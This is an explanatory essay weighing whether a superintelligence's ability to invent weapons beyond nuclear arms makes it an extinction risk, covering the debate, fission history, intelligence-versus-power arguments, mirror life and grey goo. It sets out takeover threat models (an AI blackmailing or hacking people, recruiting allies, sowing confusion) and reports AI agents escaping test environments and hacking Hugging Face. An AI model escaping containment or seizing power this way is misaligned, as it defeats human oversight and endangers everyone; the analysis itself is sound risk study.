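# Whether a superintelligence's destructive options, including weapons more powerful than nuclear arms, make it an extinction-level risk

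## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody has announced one, but the leading AI companies aim to build systems general enough to do anything a human can do. A number of researchers, including some at those companies, believe that going further could kill everyone. One argument for this belief is that a superintelligence might invent weapons worse than nuclear arms. Physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to building a working bomb in under seven years, and a superintelligence could be far better at physics than they were. Nobody can say in advance what it would want. A counterargument is that people have grown vastly more capable over the centuries and, by many measures, less violent.

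Definitions of superintelligence vary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about the danger for two decades, defines it in *The Problem* (2024) as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The American government now uses the term more loosely and seems to include systems people already use. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start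 of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

### The argument and the reply

A "destructive option" here means a course of action an agent could take that would do great harm.

1. Greater intelligence opens more destructive options, some of them beyond nuclear arms.
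2. Nobody can predict a superintelligence's goals or reliably set them.
3. Nothing else could stop a superintelligence whose goals led it to do harm.
4. So there is a serious chance that everyone dies.

The argument is about an AI that acts on its own goals. A person using a powerful AI to make weapons would be a separate danger, though the argument's first step is also relevant to that danger.

Step 1 rests on the idea that intelligence put humans in charge of the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, explain this idea using chess. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they are sure that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat any human, though they cannot name the moves it will play. They are just as sure that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, by some strategy or technology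 that no one can now describe. The comparison is imperfect because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI would start without factories, soldiers or laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could acquire what it lacked by paying people, blackmailing them or hacking the systems that run infrastructure.

Step 2 comes from how companies make these systems. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and no engineer writes the goals in. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that a system may give answers that please people without "pursuing goals we intended".

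An AI with unpredictable goals would not necessarily kill people, so the argument needs a reason why it might. Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy of orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still clear their forests because they want the land. An AI could similarly be indifferent to humans and take what they occupy to serve its own goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as only a possibility. Extra resources and continued operation might help a system achieve its objective, but according to the paper, it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

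Paul Christiano has given the fullest recent statement of step 3. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he expects an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. In his scenario, ordinary people would not know whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing it or a technology company. No real case on that scale supports the scenario, and it leaves open what defenders with capable AI systems of their own might do.

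MIRI's researchers hold that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Others claim only that the chance of extinction is large enough to act on. Both versions of the claim depend on all three premises, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

The opposing argument takes the same form:

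1. Over the centuries humans have become far more capable, in weapons as in everything else.
2. Over the same centuries, by many measures, they have become less violent, a trend for which the psychologist Steven Pinker has assembled the best-known data.
3. So greater capability does not by itself make a mind more dangerous.
4. So a superintelligence need not be more dangerous than people are.

Rendall and colleagues collect some reasons why the pattern might continue. Rapid growth could remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. AGI could help states check that others keep to arms-control agreements, and it might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and errors of judgement that start wars. These reasons all concern wars between states advised by AI, not a conflict between an AI and humanity. Rendall and colleagues themselves conclude that a race to build AGI could endanger human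 survival.

The two arguments conflict less directly than they seem to. Someone who believes the second can fully accept step 1 of the first, since humans did gain more destructive options and mostly left them unused. The dispute is over goals, and whether the thing that made people gentler as they grew more capable would also work on a machine. The conclusion "need not be more dangerous" is also modest, since it can be true while there is still a serious chance of disaster. The historical record therefore answers the extinction argument only if there is some reason to expect the trend to carry over to machines.

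### Three levels of disaster

Some people who warn of "doom" from AI mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

- **Extinction** is the death of every human being.
- A **global catastrophe** kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation, but leaves survivors.
- An **existential catastrophe** is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as lasting loss of control over it.

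Christiano fears an "AI takeover", in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. In a transcript in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. He adds that even a takeover without deaths would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

An AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe if people never regained control, even if nobody died. If it killed a third of humanity but the survivors shut the systems down and rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It would be extinction only if it killed everybody.

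Strong evidence that a group of AI agents could seize most of the world's computer networks would be good evidence that AI could cause enormous harm. But it would not show much about whether the systems could reach people in remote valleys and on small islands, or whether survivors could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki's central point is that human populations are scattered and live in different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Likewise, proof that some people would always survive would not rule out permanent loss of control.

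### How the idea developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, first developed the idea in a 1965 paper. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition is an early form of step 2. Good wrote much less about weapons in the paper.

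Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, turned the idea into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that whoever reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. International relations scholars, including Rendall and colleagues, still cite the book for this second claim.

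In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The signatures show that leading AI scientists shared the worry, but not which argument persuaded them, because the statement gives none.

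Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They distinguish "hard calls", such as how exactly events would unfold, from "easy calls", such as the outcome in the title. The "if" is deliberate because they think governments could still agree to stop, and they cite the Cold War and the repair of the ozone layer as crises that humanity has handled.

### The debate in late 2026

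AI agents now do a crucial part of the engineering of new AI systems. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by some thirty governments, judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. However, the report came out in February, before that attack.

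Anthropic disclosed break-outs by its own models that same summer. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in posts that the two firms "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

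Two days later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's promises, gave a fair assessment of how much Coxon's resignation proves. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he treats Coxon as a good witness to what people inside the laboratories think, but a weaker one on questions outside his expertise. Marcus accepts that AI carries many real risks but rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy.

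Senator Bernie Sanders called for an agreement with China to ban superintelligence. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes a Kill Switch Act, introduced by a Democrat and a Republican in the House, that would require the largest companies to keep a way to disable their systems quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

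President Trump answered on 14 September that talk of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". His main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), were that efforts to limit AI were part of a conspiracy and that only China would gain from them. His adviser David Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). Neither charge addresses the steps of the argument, but Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which amounts to denying step 3.

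Scientific sceptics have better arguments. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the agents in the summer's incidents did exactly what people had asked of them, inside badly designed enclosures. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October, reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will appear overnight because progress comes gradually and in many fields. Michael I. Jordan, another founder of modern machine learning, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026).

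LeCun's point about today's systems doesn't refute the argument, which is about a later system. The point about gradual progress matters more, because step 3 becomes much harder to defend if capabilities grow slowly enough for people to see and repair each failure.

Christiano doubts that there will be time. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, held on 9–11 November, by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and he described a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. Hinton, his host, said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano also contradicts Trump by defining a takeover as a situation in which the president would have no more success in stopping the AI than a private citizen would have against the US military. Christiano wants developers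 to slow down now, while they still can, by "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist.

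## Why would greater intelligence bring more ways to do harm?

The extinction argument begins with the claim that a more intelligent agent has more destructive options. This claim rests on a view of intelligence as a kind of search. An agent has an enormous number of possible actions, most of which won't achieve its goal. A more intelligent agent is better at finding the few that will.

Suppose a project has ten stages, with ten possible choices at each, and only one combination works. There are ten billion combinations, so someone trying one per second could need more than 300 years. Someone who understands the problem well enough to narrow each stage to two plausible choices has only 1,024 combinations to try, which takes about 17 minutes. Their understanding lets them find the working combination in time to use it, without changing what is physically possible.

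In the best-known formal definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence is an agent's average performance across all the tasks a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses this definition as a loose guide. To meet the report's standard for superintelligence, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

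Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines intelligence more narrowly: of two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent is the one whose hypotheses pass their tests more often. This separates intelligence from knowledge, which matters because even a brilliant agent may make no progress if it lacks a crucial fact.

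### The option-set argument

If a stronger agent can take every action open to a weaker one, it can serve any goal at least as well, because it can always copy the weaker agent's best action.

The result applies equally to curing diseases and killing people, and it doesn't show which the agent will pursue. Surgeons, for example, know more ways to kill than most people do, but hardly any surgeons use them.

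The argument also assumes that the stronger agent's options (B) include all of the weaker agent's (A). A brilliant prisoner cannot order an army to move, though a mediocre general can. A new AI system might be far better than people at planning and still be unable to do things that any adult with a passport and a bank account can do. Even where B does contain A, the stronger agent may gain nothing. For example, no amount of intelligence lets a player beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses. Other agents can also react to a new option. If rivals know that a state is close to a new weapon, they may attack it for that reason, leaving it worse off than if it had never had the option.

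So the mathematics shows only that greater intelligence *can* add destructive options. How many it adds depends on how hard it is to carry out an idea.

### From an idea to a bomb, 1933–1945

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read that Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, had given a speech dismissing the hope of getting useful power from atoms. Szilard thought of a way to do it. If an atom of some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. He needed no equipment to work this out, but he did need to know about the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. He didn't know which element would work. He wanted to test them all but couldn't raise the money, and the few he tried failed.

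In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of the atoms, but Fermi thought he had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed this up. A better reasoner with Fermi's results might have realised that the atoms had split, or at least known which chemical test to run.

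Four years later two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found a much lighter element in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden. Within days she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, and calculated how much energy this released. By the spring of 1939 teams in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium also releases extra neutrons. Physicists could not calculate how many from the theory of the time, so someone had to measure it.

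Szilard now had the element he needed but no means of using it. In August 1939 he helped draft a letter warning President Roosevelt, and had Albert Einstein sign it so that the president would take notice. Even so, the American effort stayed small until late 1941. Meanwhile, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham calculated that a bomb could be light enough for an aircraft to carry. They were right, although they lacked good measurements and greatly underestimated how much uranium it would need.

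From 1942 most of the work on the atomic bomb was industrial. The huge American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the bomb material took more than four-fifths of the project's budget of about $2 billion. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4%. In 1944 the laboratory measured the first material from a reactor, found that one planned design would not work with it, and had to reorganise around another. A bomb of that design exploded in a desert test on 16 July 1945. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later had never had a full test, because its designers were confident in it and had little uranium to spare.

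Admiral William Leahy assured President Truman that the atomic bomb project would fail: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives" (quoted in Nielsen 2025, *ASI existential risk*).

A superintelligence that started work in 1934 might have avoided the four years of confusion over uranium and later saved the bomb's designers much of their time. It would still have needed a government's support and about three years to build and run the plants. Better thinking could have shortened that stage too, since engineers later found ways to produce the same uranium with a small fraction of the energy that Oak Ridge used, although someone would still have had to build the machines.

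### Does intelligence endanger those who have it?

Nielsen, a physicist, calls deep understanding of reality "intrinsically dual use". His example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce nuclear weapons but also semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and people could not have had the benefits without the dangerous knowledge. If he is right, a system built purely to make discoveries would find destructive options even if nobody asked for them.

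Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. In about 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has acquired several means of destroying itself, including nuclear war, mostly in the last century, while horseshoe crabs have created none in more than 450 million years. Klotz thinks this follows from the nature of intelligence, because a species that can reshape its surroundings can also upset them in ways it can't predict. He argues that an artificial general intelligence would have the same problem even if its goals matched ours.

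The comparison between humans and horseshoe crabs is limited evidence because it sets a single young species against a group of species that has lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Humans are also the only example of a species with general intelligence, and they have not gone extinct. Organisms without brains can cause environmental disasters too. Cyanobacteria, which Klotz uses as an example of a safe strategy, filled the atmosphere with oxygen that was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. Klotz also accepts that a more advanced intelligence might prevent disasters that no species has yet been able to avert, such as asteroid strikes. His evidence supports the claim that greater capability has given humans new ways to destroy themselves, but it doesn't show that intelligent species usually use them.

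### Intelligence is not power

Many critics of the extinction argument accept that intelligence helps an agent find options, but deny that it brings the power to carry them out. The most influential are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They divide intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and define power as the ability to change one's environment. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

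The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, yet a country with many people like him built a global empire. Szilard's position in 1939 fits this argument, since he understood the danger before almost anyone else but needed Einstein's signature to get a hearing.

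In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the world. Most of the difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. Very clever people today earn somewhat more than average, but they do not run the world. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the quickest mathematician of his time.

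Sienicki and Sienicki name four things besides intelligence that can affect an AI's power: the ability to act on its own, resources such as money and equipment, authority to make decisions, and coordination with people or other systems. They do not think every route to disaster requires all four. For example, a system without formal authority can still influence events if people act on what it tells them.

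One reply is that an AI could use its intelligence to acquire the other things it needs. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, answers Patel by arguing that powerful people can draw on more than their own brains because they hire physicists. An AI with money could also hire people, and it could run other AIs. This reply works best for an AI that already has money and permission to act, or can get them unnoticed, and it does not show that intelligence alone is enough.

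A better reply to Grace's point about the Manhattan Project is that nobody could make a second von Neumann, but people can copy a computer program along with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, companies could run about ten billion copies for every one they run today. Copies could also share what they learned far faster than people can. Grace herself says that the total amount of AI thinking matters. She writes that systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating.

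That would replace the physicists of the Manhattan Project, but not the people who built and ran the plants. An AI would need robots or human workers for that, so its ability to persuade matters. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that events are already proving them wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so this is weak evidence that an AI could persuade workers to help build a weapon that might kill them. It might not need to persuade them of that, though, if they didn't know what they were building.

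### How far do experiments set the pace?

However many copies an AI could run, they might all have to wait for the same experiment. Luuk's model makes this precise. An agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. With probability b it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r would lead to progress. Its chance of progress at each test is therefore

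b + (1 − b)r.

Suppose an ordinary agent has b = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has b = 0.9. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, their chances of progress are about 0.11 and 0.90, so the superintelligence advances roughly eight times as fast. If half are productive, it advances less than twice as fast. However rare productive hypotheses are, it cannot advance more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

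Greater intelligence also doesn't shorten the time each test takes. In simulations where a physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time for the physical task and 9.4 for the digital one. When Luuk made some steps in the digital task wait for outside approval, the superintelligence's lead over the ordinary agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

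The ninefold limit follows from Luuk's assumptions, since b cannot exceed 1 and he chose 0.1 for the ordinary agent. When he set the ordinary agent's b at 0.009, the superintelligence was up to 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured how well human scientists choose their experiments, so no one knows which figure is more accurate. The agent in the model also tests one idea at a time, while a well-funded AI could use many laboratories at once.

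Some tests become unnecessary once enough data exist. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories judged the state of the arsenal largely by computer simulation, using data from about a thousand earlier tests. An AI could probably learn far more from existing data than people have. But for a weapon based on unfamiliar physics, such data might not exist.

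Luuk accepts that physical experiments would not slow an AI down in every case. A purely digital attack can go through many rounds of trial and error quickly. An AI might also gain control of something destructive that already exists, in which case it would need to discover very little.

*AI as Normal Technology* also points to delays after the invention stage. In a talk for the Internet Archive in January 2026, Kapoor said that factories took about 40 years to electrify after the dynamo arrived because their owners had to reorganise everything around it. When AI speeds up one step, the other steps become the bottleneck. Programmers who write a hundred times as much code, for instance, need someone to review it. This is a good reason to expect the economic benefits of AI to come slowly, but it applies less well to weapons, because a weapon needs only one builder, whereas thousands of factory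 owners each had to find electricity worthwhile. The atomic bomb, for example, came nine years before a nuclear reactor first supplied a public electricity grid in 1954.

Economists can also put a limit on research that still needs people for some tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves that, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and humans must do the rest, unlimited computing raises research capacity only to

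L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which is below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most four times as fast as it would with people alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. Tasks that only humans can do therefore limit the speed of research, but the limit rises quickly as the number of those tasks falls.

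More thinking may also bring diminishing returns. Grace suggests that AI could bring a brief golden age of science before the easy discoveries run out again, and that progress would be very fast only in fields where a lack of thinking had been the main obstacle. It may be impossible to get much better at some tasks, such as forecasting the weather far ahead. She guesses there is a lot of room above human ability, but says this isn't obvious. Genewein and colleagues agree that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the difficulty of some computations would still limit it. These limits don't rule out any particular weapon.

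### What current systems can already do

Mathematics is the clearest case of discovery by reasoning alone, because a proof needs no laboratory. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Genewein and colleagues mention another AI result from 2026, a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. AI can now help to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve alone. In the history of the bomb, such results are closer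 to Meitner and Frisch's explanation of fission than to the plants at Oak Ridge that enriched the uranium.

Software offers a closer parallel to weapons. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it. The project used its findings for repairs, but an attacker could use the same list to break in. This is an example of the option-set argument in a field where testing an idea takes seconds.

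Biology lies somewhere in between. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for working viruses that infect only bacteria. Most of the designs they tested failed, so laboratory testing was still necessary, but the AI had made the search much shorter.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that kind of help. Both companies were asking whether AI could help amateurs do what experts can already do. That danger is real, but it concerns the spread of known weapons, and a model could pose it without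 being able to invent anything new.

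## What could be more destructive than a nuclear weapon?

A new weapon could be more powerful than a nuclear bomb by releasing more energy, killing more people for the same money and effort, or reaching more of the world. More energy would add the least to the risk of extinction, because nuclear weapons can already destroy any city. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to reach people on every continent and on remote islands, which depends on how far the weapon's effects spread and how many copies the attacker can afford.

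### Energy

A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly what an adult gets from half a day's food. TNT is dangerous because it releases this energy almost instantly.

| Source | Energy in tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| 1 kg of uranium-235, if every atom splits | about 20,000 |
| Hiroshima bomb (1945) | 15,000 |
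| 1 kg of antimatter meeting 1 kg of matter | 43 million |
| Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded (1961) | 50 million |
| All of today's nuclear weapons | a few billion |
| Chicxulub asteroid impact | about 100 trillion |

The Soviet Union designed the Tsar Bomba for 100 megatons (million tons of TNT) and halved the yield for the test. Bigger bombs are physically possible, but they waste energy. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so the distance at which it flattens buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield. The Tsar Bomba released about 3,300 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, but its blast could flatten only about 220 times the area. Fifty one-megaton bombs would flatten nearly four times as much land as a single 50-megaton bomb. This is one reason both superpowers later built smaller warheads in greater numbers.

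Antimatter holds more usable energy per kilogram than any other known substance. When a particle meets its antimatter counterpart, the mass of both can turn entirely into energy, whereas fission converts only about a thousandth of uranium's mass. For a kilogram of each, Einstein's formula E = mc² gives

2 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ joules,

or 43 megatons. The Tsar Bomba weighed 27 tonnes and released only slightly more.

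However, particle laboratories have made only about 20 billionths of a gram of antimatter, enough to release about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Making antimatter takes at least as much energy as it later releases, and existing accelerators use at least a billion times as much. At that rate, making a kilogram would take all the world's electricity for more than a million years. A superintelligence might find a far more efficient process, but it would still have to supply the energy and keep the antimatter from touching its container, and the result would be a much lighter version of a bomb that already exists.

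The asteroid that struck Chicxulub, in Mexico, 66 million years ago wiped out most species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. It released tens of thousands of times as much energy as all of today's nuclear weapons could. The Earth receives about that much energy from the Sun every month, but the impact was deadly because it released the energy all at once and threw up enough dust and soot to darken the sky around the world. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit in 2022, but the Chicxulub asteroid was hundreds of thousands of times heavier.

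An attacker could also build more of the bombs that already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. They argue that if AI and robots made the world's industry many times larger, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. Industry on that scale could be dangerous even without weapons. If fusion power stations produced about 5,000 times as much energy as people produce now, or half as much as the Earth gets from sunlight, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. An AI that was merely indifferent to people could cause this kind of harm.

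### Weapons that copy themselves

Destroying ten times as many cities takes roughly ten times as many bombs. A self-replicating weapon works differently, because it makes copies of itself. If the number of copies doubles every T hours, then N copies become

N × 2^(t/T)

after t hours. A single copy needs only 33 doublings to outnumber the people on Earth, and starting with a thousand copies saves just ten of them. The amount an attacker releases therefore makes little difference to how far the weapon can spread, and a cheap attack could do as much harm as an expensive one. But no real population doubles forever. Its members run out of food or places to live, or something kills them, so the danger depends mainly on what would stop the growth.

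Disease is the only self-replicating weapon that states have made from living things. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. The Black Death, a natural disease, killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an engineered disease could be worse, and that a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared strong defences. Evolution doesn't select diseases for how many people they kill, so natural ones may not show how deadly a designed one could be. But no one has shown that a single disease can have all the properties this scenario requires.

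### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems would probably struggle to recognise mirror bacteria, because immune systems identify microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have the same difficulty. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause "pervasive lethal infections" in a large share of plant and animal species, including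 humans. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it is safe. Their warning is more credible because most of them began as sceptics and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) also treats catastrophic harm as plausible and puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the American research institute RAND, puts it 10 to 30 years away.

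Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the alarm is premature. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Zhu points out that nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. A mirror bacterium might also provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports new modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

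The two sides also disagree about when to act. Zhu suggests waiting until someone has built an ordinary cell from parts, which would still leave time to regulate the much harder mirror version. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against this kind of plan in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They say that there would be few reliable early warnings and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. Zhu's plan assumes a long gap between the two achievements, but a superintelligence doing the research could make that gap much shorter.

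Mirror bacteria would make a poor weapon for any state, because they would threaten its own people and crops. An AI could not catch a disease, so it would not have that reason to hold back. It would still have a reason not to release the bacteria if it needed people to run its power stations.

### Self-copying machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days, given enough material, they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler warned that such machines could escape and reduce the living world to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

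Drexler's arithmetic leaves out the limits on energy and raw materials, which Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, examined in 2000. Machines that consumed living things would give off heat, and faster machines would run hotter, making them easier to detect. Freitas estimated that machines working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume all life on Earth. Detection would help only if a defence were ready, since even 20 months is little time to develop one.

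The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that assemblers could work, arguing that their mechanical fingers would be too thick and sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that cells already put molecules together precisely without such fingers, using enzymes and protein-building ribosomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same evidence to argue that at least some kinds of atomically precise manufacturing are possible. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they don't show that grey goo is possible, because bacteria have been copying themselves for more than three billion years without consuming everything else. An artificial machine with no natural enemies might spread further, but nobody has a design complete enough to test.

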